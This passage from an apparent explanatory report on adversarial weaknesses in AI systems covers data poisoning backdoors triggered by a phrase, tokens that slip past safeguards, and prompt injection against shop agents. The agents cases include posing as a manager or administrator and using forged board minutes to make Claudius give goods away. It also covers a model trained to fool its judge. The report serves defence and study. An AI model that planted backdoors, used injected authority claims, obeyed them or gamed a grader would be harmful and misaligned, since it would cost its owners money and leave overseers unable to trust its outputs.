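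It is unclear to what extent the leading models of 2026 still have this fault. Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 as affected, but the forum post they cite for Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different problem, in which the model continues an unfinished prompt. For GPT-6, they cite a user's report of endless repetition.

Under-trained tokens can also affect safety. Land and Bartolo warn that a token from outside the training text may make a model less reliable at refusing dangerous requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues report that such tokens can get past safeguards in models from several companies. The researchers informed nine providers. More generally, safety training covers fewer languages and formats than a model has learned to handle, so the model may refuse a request in plain English but answer it in a language or format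 that safety training didn't cover.

### Planting material in the training data

If a string never appears in the training data, the model learns nothing about it. If it appears in only a few documents, those documents determine what the model learns about it, and their author may have written them for that purpose. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that a model learns a behaviour its makers did not intend. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas prompt injection uses text that a trained model reads while in use.

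Attackers often want a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because the testers don't know the phrase and the model behaves normally without it.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

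The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in each training set. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers unlikely:

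perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token in turn. If every token had a 1 in 50 chance, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the two sets of output. By their standard, a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly deteriorated.

The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 planted documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, though the models still wrote normally without it.

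Larger models were no harder to poison in these runs. According to Anthropic, the smallest model was the last to respond to the 250 documents and ended with a rise of about 240, while the two largest reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the four sizes finished much closer together.

### Why a fixed number matters more than a fixed share

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the training text, the number of documents would be

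share × tokens in the training data / 1,680

The table applies this formula to the four models with a share of 0.1%, and gives the share that 250 documents made up.

| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
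| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data, an attacker does not need to plant more of them as the data grows, so developers of very large models cannot rely on volume for protection. A larger collection also draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more opportunities to get the same 250 documents included.

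So small a share of planted documents adds almost nothing to the average error that training reduces, but it can still have an effect, probably because nothing in the ordinary text contradicts it. If the trigger appears only in the planted documents, each one changes the model's response to it in the same direction, and the rest of the text gives no reason to change it back. The phrases from a video game that fooled Cylance's malware detector may have gained their influence in a similar way. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of clean text they are trained on.

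The pattern also held in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the researchers trained an existing model further so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. In another, they planted examples in the data used to further train two finished models, so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. For one of these models, they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and the number of planted examples still mattered far more than their share of the data.

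The figure of 250 documents applies only to making a model produce gibberish. This is a simple behaviour that does limited harm, though it could make a model useless on a page that contained the trigger. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safeguards. It is also unclear whether the number of documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

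### Defences against planted documents

Someone who plants documents has to act before the developer inspects the data and the finished model, unlike the adaptive attackers who broke published defences for language models. Anthropic therefore considers data poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, and argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set.

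The developer's advantage depends on knowing what to look for. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the planted ones. A filter could probably pick out 250 that turn into gibberish, because they look so unlike normal text. Documents that teach a less conspicuous behaviour would be harder to spot. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data, so filtering cannot be the only defence. They recommend also searching the finished model for hidden behaviours.

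Further training on clean text may also help. In the language-switching experiment, it gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the planted documents had been distributed. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results on how well backdoors survive the refinement a model goes through before release, and none closely matches the new experiments. Souly and colleagues did not refine their poisoned models in this way, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would still affect a chatbot once it was released.

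## AI agents talked into bad deals

A customer can try to get a discount from an AI shopkeeper just by writing to it, whereas someone who wants to influence a language model by planting documents has to act before its developer finishes training it. Since 2023, customers have talked AI agents into offering a new car for a dollar and giving away the contents of a vending machine. Companies have also lost money through chatbot errors when nobody had tried to deceive the chatbot, and those errors need different fixes.

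### From language model to agent

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that can act on that text. They write instructions, known as the system prompt, and a list of tools the model may use. The program sends the model these and the latest messages. If the model outputs an ordinary message, the program sends it to the customer. If the model outputs a tool request in the agreed format, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again.

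In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, order stock, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window.

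A language model receives its owner's instructions, customers' messages and the contents of web pages as one stream of text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give those labels. If a customer types "give me a discount" in the name box, an ordinary checkout program stores it as a name, but a language model may treat it as an instruction.

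Prompt injection is text that leads a language model to follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In a direct injection, a user writes the text in the chat to override the owner's instructions. In an indirect injection, someone hides it in material the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page. Developers train models to resist both by following an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text so that the model obeys the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Like any other learned behaviour, following this hierarchy can have gaps.

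Customers are entitled to ask for a lower price, and an agent that gives too much away when they do has bargained badly. A customer who pretends to be the shop's manager, however, is attempting prompt injection. Many of the conversations below contained both haggling and injection attempts.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that the site's chat window ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that he asked the chatbot to write computer code and it did. His screenshots spread, and other people came to see what else it would do.

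Chris Bakke told a car dealership's chatbot that its job was to agree with customers and to call every answer legally binding. He then offered a dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* reports that the car sold for more than $76,000. According to The Decoder, another visitor, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and got the price of a used car cut from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a resort included. Fraser's price was only 7% lower, so a salesperson reading the conversation later might well have taken it for a real deal.

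The dealer did not honour the one-dollar offer. The chatbot had no tool for selling a car, so its acceptance was only a message. Aharon Horwitz, whose company Fullpath supplied the chatbot, said visitors had spent hours trying to trick it and failed far more often than they succeeded. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the chatbot often refused. But visitors lost nothing when an attempt failed, and the public saw mainly the successes.

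Fullpath shut down that dealer's chatbot. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian tried the company's chatbots and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction would have stopped White, but Bakke and Fraser were both asking about cars. The dealer's chat later returned without the power to negotiate, which addresses their exploits much more directly.

### The airline that had to pay for its chatbot's mistake

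In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but did not get the reduction.

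In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the reduced fare would have cost C$979.48 and awarded Moffatt the difference from the price paid, C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers need not check one part of a website against another.

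Moffatt had not manipulated the airline's chatbot. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the airline never explained how it worked. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline had carelessly given misleading information, and that relying on this information was reasonable and had cost Moffatt money. Someone who had just ordered a chatbot to agree to everything would find it hard to argue that relying on its answer was reasonable.

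### Discounts and losses in Anthropic's shop

Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in San Francisco under the name Claudius. Almost all its customers worked for Anthropic, and many immediately tried to make it misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous substances but was much easier to persuade on prices. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it then let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become popular in the office.

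One employee asked Claudius why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent also made expensive mistakes that customers did little to cause. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It kept charging $3 for a drink that employees could get free from the refrigerator next to it. The largest fall in its net worth came after it bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

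It is hard to say which kind of failure the cube sales were. Anthropic first reported that Claudius had quoted prices without doing any research, but its December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), says that mischievous employees goaded Claudius into selling at a loss. Both can be true, because customers who know that an agent does not check its costs have a reason to keep asking for quotes.

Anthropic suspects that much of this came from training the model to be helpful. Developers reward a chatbot for giving people what they ask for. That suits an assistant, but it left a gap when the company used the same model to run a shop, because a shopkeeper who does the same will lose money.

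### A manager with the same weaknesses

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. They gave it customer records, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. They also let it collect payment before ordering. Weekly losses mostly stopped, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to fixed procedures. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery times longer but more realistic.

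A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to stop the giveaways. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the business the whole price rather than part of it. It approved about eight in nine of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and tended to make the same mistakes.

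Customers also found tricks that didn't involve discounts. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, to speak for a whole department. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive.

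The better results are good evidence that the agents had become more competent with honest customers, but weaker evidence that they could resist dishonest ones. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in the second phase, and it says that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic took the experiment to a newspaper to find people who had not tired of this.

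### Free snacks at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The columnist Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote about it in an article that To Vima republished. The first version used the older Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules when it had a handful of customers, but then the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists.

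One reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought and gave away a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation. By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in debt.

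Claudius also made some errors without a journalist talking it into them. Stern found a colleague searching the side of the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there.

After a week the second version took over, running on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as its manager. It refused price cuts and special orders for a while. Long then produced a forged company document and forged board minutes, according to which the board had suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

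A second agent that independently caught nine out of ten bad decisions would cut the damage by 90%. But Seymour's judgement was not independent, because it used the same kind of model as Claudius and received its evidence from Claudius. Neither agent could confirm who sat on the board except by reading more text.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up and it lost track of its original goals among the later messages. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers the public. The first explanation fits Long's 140 messages well but the forged minutes less well, since an agent that remembered its goals could still have believed that its board had changed them.

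### Shops and courts in 2026

In February 2026, Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reported on a British shop owner whose chat assistant offered a customer 25% off, then let the customer negotiate the discount up to 80%. The customer ordered goods for more than £8,000 and threatened to sue when the owner tried to cancel. The story is based on the owner's Reddit post.

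*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal's discussion of the case, adds that the assistant had no authority to give discounts and invented a code for this one. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. That workaround weakens the customer's position, because a rejected code strongly suggests that something is wrong. The legal question is harder when a customer sees no such warning and trusts an official chat service.

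In June, another car dealer had to decide whether to honour a chatbot's offer. The chatbot at BMW Toronto had offered to buy back a car, and the dealer withdrew the offer as too high (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*). Nobody had manipulated the chatbot. The dealer eventually honoured the offer, and now only people make its buy-back offers.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, held a company responsible for a chatbot that wrongly described two cosmetic doctors as specialists. According to the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company had called this a regrettable technical oversight and reworked the chatbot. The association sued because the company would not sign a promise to stop such claims. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists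 the ruling as not final because the court allowed an appeal.

A Chinese court decided for the company. City News Service reports that a chatbot gave a user named Liang wrong information, insisted that it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan if it proved to be wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding offer because it has no legal capacity of its own. The decision conflicts with the Canadian ruling less directly than it seems to, because Moffatt claimed that a company had been careless with information about its own fares, whereas Liang also wanted payment on a promise that the chatbot had made up.

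DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the German and Canadian cases as signs that companies may become strictly liable for what their chatbots tell consumers, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. The Canadian tribunal did not apply strict liability, since it found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. As of mid-June, the law firm knew of no similar US ruling. California has passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

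### Training an attacker against several defenders

The journalists needed days to wear Claudius down. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections automatically, to help OpenAI train other models to resist them. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

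In each round, the training program chose a task for a defending model, such as answering a question from a set of emails. It also chose a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining simulated private data, and one place where the attacker could change the text. The attacker could test a draft on the defender and revise it. When it submitted a final version, automatic checks gave it no reward if it had broken the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. The defender then continued its task with the attack in place.

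The attacker earned a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earned one for both resisting the attack and completing its original task, because an agent that refused to read any email would resist attacks but be useless. Training then adjusted both models. As the defenders learned to stop one method, the attacker succeeded less often until it found another.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against several defenders with different strengths. It then learned to look for each one's weaknesses. DeepMind gave AlphaStar a league of opponents for a similar reason.

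OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real target, a vending machine in its office built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Fraser had used the same basic idea on the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot three years earlier.

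### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and held back several kinds of material for testing. It ranked a collection of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one complete set of tasks in each area of use, such as web search, and one entire area, agents that write software. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test.

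In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents. It could test each attack on GPT-5.6 before submitting it. On average, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 on the attacks that people had written for the competition and, after correcting one grading error, found that it resisted all of them.

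The 4% and the 50% come from very different tests. The 4% is an average over attempts in one set of scenarios, while the harder tests included attacks that OpenAI selected because they often worked. Some of the tests also contain ambiguous cases or grading errors that prevent any model from getting a perfect score.

Even a 4% success rate can be high for an agent that anyone may approach repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 17 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some goals may be nearly impossible and others fairly easy. The exercise left out the filters and other safeguards around a model in a real product, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

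A more important reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 had learned from the attacks of GPT-Red, the same model that supplied the attacks for the exercise. GPT-Red could adapt its messages to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had trained it only against models up to GPT-5.5. The Go program KataGo also did well against the adversaries it had trained with, then lost to newly trained ones. An attacker trained from the start against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

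Wallace and colleagues say robustness is "far from solved", and they expect attackers to become more capable. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images and on attacks spread over several messages. The second gap matters particularly for shops, because a model that resists each hostile message on its own may still give in to a customer who keeps trying. At the *Wall Street Journal*, Long's first success took more than 140 messages.

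### Limits in the code around the agent

A shop can also accept that customers will sometimes persuade the model, and limit the resulting losses. The vending machine in OpenAI's office had a minimum price that the software enforced regardless of the price the agent chose. This floor held in the sense that GPT-Red's goals went no lower than $0.50, but the shop still lost $99.50 on an item that cost $100 and sold for $0.50.

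A floor based on cost would work better. If c is what the shop paid for an item and m is the smallest acceptable margin, the program can refuse any price below

c × (1 + m)

With a minimum margin of 10%, an item that cost $100 could not sell for less than $110. The program has to take the cost from the supplier's invoice, since an agent that accepts forged minutes may also accept a forged cost. The rule must also be in the code. Seymour Cash had told Claudius never to accept a margin under 50%, but that instruction was only a message, and a later message could cancel it. The drawback of a fixed floor is that the shop can no longer clear out stale stock without asking a person.

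Customers can get around a price floor through other concessions, such as refunds and store credits. Both went up when Seymour cut discounts, so the program would have to limit them as well. A limit on each purchase has a similar weakness. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the *Wall Street Journal*'s Claudius began with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. Twelve purchases at that limit would have used up $960, so a shop also needs a weekly or monthly limit on total spending.

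Checking identity in code would address the trick that worked for both Fraser and GPT-Red. The program can look up which account sent a message and allow only the owner's account to change the rules. Nothing a customer writes would then make them an administrator. This does not help when the real owner's agent reads a hostile web page, because the orders then come from the owner's account.

Human approval covers cases that no programmer foresaw, such as a contract for onions. In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius no direct access to payments, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. People can be deceived too. A PlayStation costs several times the newsroom's $80 limit, so somebody may have had to approve that purchase. But a person who receives surprising board minutes can call a board member to check them. Approval also takes time, and staff who confirm hundreds of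 small sales a day will probably stop reading the requests. Approval makes most sense for large purchases and for offers like BMW Toronto's, where one mistake does more harm than the delay.

None of these limits would have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot caused a loss without using any tool. For refunds, prices and professional qualifications, a company can have its program show approved text instead of the model's answer. The chatbot then handles fewer questions by itself, and the company has to keep the text up to date.

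## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in how much knowledge the exploit takes, what caused the gap, and how well the repair worked. A persistent customer with no technical knowledge can talk an agent like Claudius into a bad deal, but beating KataGo takes a strategy that nobody is known to have used before a program found it.

| Case | Source of the gap | Who found it | Access and effort | Repair | Did it hold? |
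|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Rybka | Fixed piece values and a short search | Strong players | Ordinary games, much trial and error | Deeper search, learned evaluation | Mostly; programs still misjudge some fortresses |
| Poker: Claudico | Merged hands and missing bet sizes | Professionals and its own developers | Ordinary play, game records | Its successor solved again for the actual bet | Yes against professionals; worst case unknown |
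| Go: KataGo | Rings are rare in self-play | A trained adversary, then people | A copy of the program, 10% to 14% of its training compute | Rings added to training | No, new kinds of ring won |
| Dota 2 and StarCraft II: OpenAI's bots, AlphaStar | Situations missing from training | Professionals and the public | Ordinary games | Missing items added, league training | Little tested |
| Malware: Cylance | Too much weight on harmless phrases | Two security researchers | A copy of the product, about a week | Limits on features | Yes against the known method |
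| Cameras: DARPA's robot, sign readers | Narrow training, fragile visual patterns | Marines and researchers | Disguises or printed stickers | Adversarial training, memory for signs | Only against some kinds of change |
| Language models: ChatGPT and others | Unlearned tokens, planted documents | Researchers | Chat or model weights; 250 documents | Token replacement, data filters | Mostly for tokens; little tested for documents |
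| Agents: Claudius | Training to please, trust in messages | Customers | Chat, sometimes over 100 messages | Fixed procedures, a second agent | Partly; forged papers still worked |

The table's last column depends partly on how hard people tried to break each repair. Researchers repeatedly trained new attackers against KataGo's repairs, whereas the published test of Cylance's repair mainly used the known method. A "yes" may therefore mean only that nobody has reported a new attack.

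### Skill on typical inputs

KataGo is the clearest case of a system that is very skilled on typical inputs but still has gaps. People had used it heavily since 2019 as a playing partner and for analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness with rings before their adversary did. They suggest that self-play usually uncovers and removes the easy exploits. The remaining ones are then in positions that two good players seldom reach, so more such games do little to expose them.

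Chess fits this generalisation worst. Stockfish still misjudges some fortresses, but it is now so strong that a human opponent has little chance of reaching one. General strength can therefore keep people from exploiting a gap that remains. KataGo's strength did not protect it in the same way, because the adversary could set up its ring while playing badly everywhere else.

### Faults that code can check

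KataGo's two main weaknesses allow a fair comparison between a coded repair and a trained one, because both were in the same program. A rule against passing too early stopped the pass attack in all 1,000 test games. The rule made the program only slightly weaker, as it won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits a move. Nine rounds of training against ring attacks weakened the program much more. The retrained version lost about two thirds of its games to the original, and new ring attacks still beat it.

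The program can check the passing rule exactly in every position, but it has no short rule for judging a ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later Go experiments, KataGo's developer David Wu lists some of the features that matter. The ring may enclose a large space, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing an outside group, making safe space of its own, or both, and its stones may connect firmly or loosely. These features alone give

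3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54

combinations. If the ring, the group inside it and the group outside it can each have between one and ten liberties, there are 54,000. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. Wu thinks the network fails to carry over enough of what it learns from those fights to rings, and that each adversary finds one or two flaws and stops looking. That would explain why a repair can work perfectly against one adversary and fail against the next. In an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he still counts circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with.

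Defences for image classifiers have a similar history. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of mathematically guaranteed defences, describes how adversarial training stopped attacks that altered an image in one step, and attackers then began using several steps. Defenders developed a defence against those attacks too, but attackers broke it.

The unlearned tokens in language models fit this pattern worst. Training caused that fault, but it need not return in new variants because a developer can test every token on the list. Another example is the ladder in Go, where one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board and the result may depend on a single distant stone. Ju, Wu and colleagues note in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that programs of AlphaZero's type have trouble with ladders, which people find fairly simple. KataGo's programmers wrote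 code that works out which stones a ladder can capture and gives the network the answer. In chess, however, a fortress is easy to define, but a program may need an enormous search to prove that a position is one. Whether a repair lasts therefore depends less on whether the fault came from data or code than on whether code can find every instance with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Retries against an unchanging system

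An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and can then repeat the attack if the system never changes. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They considered this realistic because developers commonly release trained models with fixed weights. Attackers could also test Cylance's product in private.

Libratus is the best example of a system that was updated while people were still playing against it. Overnight, its developers added responses to the bets that professionals had used during the day, so a weakness found on Monday might be gone by Tuesday. Tseng and colleagues propose a similar defence for Go that updates the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. This would not stop an attacker who trains against a private copy, though the resulting attack might fail against a newer version. A system that learns from its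 users also lets them plant misleading examples.

New versions do not reliably remove an old gap. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary on earlier versions of KataGo. It did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training but poorly against an even earlier one. An attack trained on that earliest version did poorly against both later ones. KataGo's weaknesses therefore changed early in training, but the ring weakness remained through the last three quarters.

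Limit poker fits the generalisation worst. Cepheus plays a fixed strategy that anyone could study for as long as they like, but retries barely help because even a perfect opponent would win almost nothing. OpenAI Five also lost few of its public games, but it is a less certain exception because people had only a few days to look for a method for beating it.

### Gaps shared by similar systems

People have used the ring attack on several other Go programs. The adversary program rarely beat the two it was tested on, partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than the new opponent's, while a person could adjust the plan. A system may therefore have the same gap even if a copied attack rarely works on it.

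Language models that grade other models' answers can share gaps too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics questions and rewarded it when the same model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The judge saw the question and the proposed answer but no answer key. Zhou kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

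Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each accepted before and after the training.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 76% | 92% |
| Smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

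Llama and Gemma had no part in the training, so the rise in their acceptance rates is good evidence of a shared weakness. The panel's 55% is weaker evidence than it looks. If its three members made their mistakes independently, they would all accept

0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47%

of the wrong answers, so most of the panel's failure comes from having three lenient judges. A test on computer programs shows more overlap. Three judges, two of them Qwen models, all accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times as many as independent mistakes would produce.

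Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing closed most of this gap. In a test on 128 questions, the original judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. It had still accepted 72% when it was only told to work out the answer itself and reject if unsure. Writing an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it made the smallest judge worse at grading programs. As Claudius's manager, Seymour Cash had a similar weakness, because it ruled on requests that Claudius had already presented to it.

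A judge can overstate a model's accuracy by at most the share of answers the model gets wrong. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it answered about 84% of the questions correctly, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

The commercial cars fit the idea of shared gaps least well. Stickers designed to fool public sign-reading networks rarely fooled the cars, although the same attacks had often carried over from one laboratory model to another. The carmakers keep their networks and training data secret, so it is unclear whether they trained their networks in a similar way.

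### Many models that fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) offer one explanation for such gaps in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers can't use the test results to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on chance.

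Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

Suppose early data show growth of 0.2 a day. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits the data, but so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. The two curves are almost identical for weeks. Later they separate, because the share of the population infected at the peak is

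1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β × D

That is 30% for the first disease and 1.5% for the second. Epidemiologists can't tell which forecast is right from the early data, however carefully they fit it. They need other information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

Neural networks have millions of adjustable weights, so they can fit the same data in many different ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The classifiers averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A network's score on ordinary photographs gave no clear indication of its score on the pixelated ones. A larger type of network, first trained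 on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate, but its scores still varied far more between seeds on some altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

A medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease had a similar problem. Ten copies of it differed more from one another on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test.

Underspecification can also give each copy of a model its own gap. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and designed a small change to the inputs that tripled one model's error but barely affected another model with equal accuracy and different random values. This may help explain why attacks on one version of KataGo sometimes failed on another. Zhou's results also varied by seed. Of five otherwise identical runs with a Gemma model, three learned to fool the judge.

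Later research on language models is mixed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 training runs, ten seeds for each of five model sizes, so that researchers could study these differences. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares copies of the smallest model on ambiguous words. The copies improved at much the same pace, but the parts of the network that mattered most were in different layers, so models with equal scores can work differently inside.

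Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far the predictions of copies trained with different random seeds differ during training. The predictions became similar, moved apart, and then slowly came back together in larger models but not in smaller ones. The copies agreed less on rare words than on common ones. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that three copies mostly agreed on tests of grammar. The median difference between the best and worst copy was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger differences tended to be on constructions that the models had learned poorly. These findings are compatible, since chance seems to matter little where a model learns a lot from its data and more where it learns little, which is also where people look for gaps.

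### Shortcuts in the data

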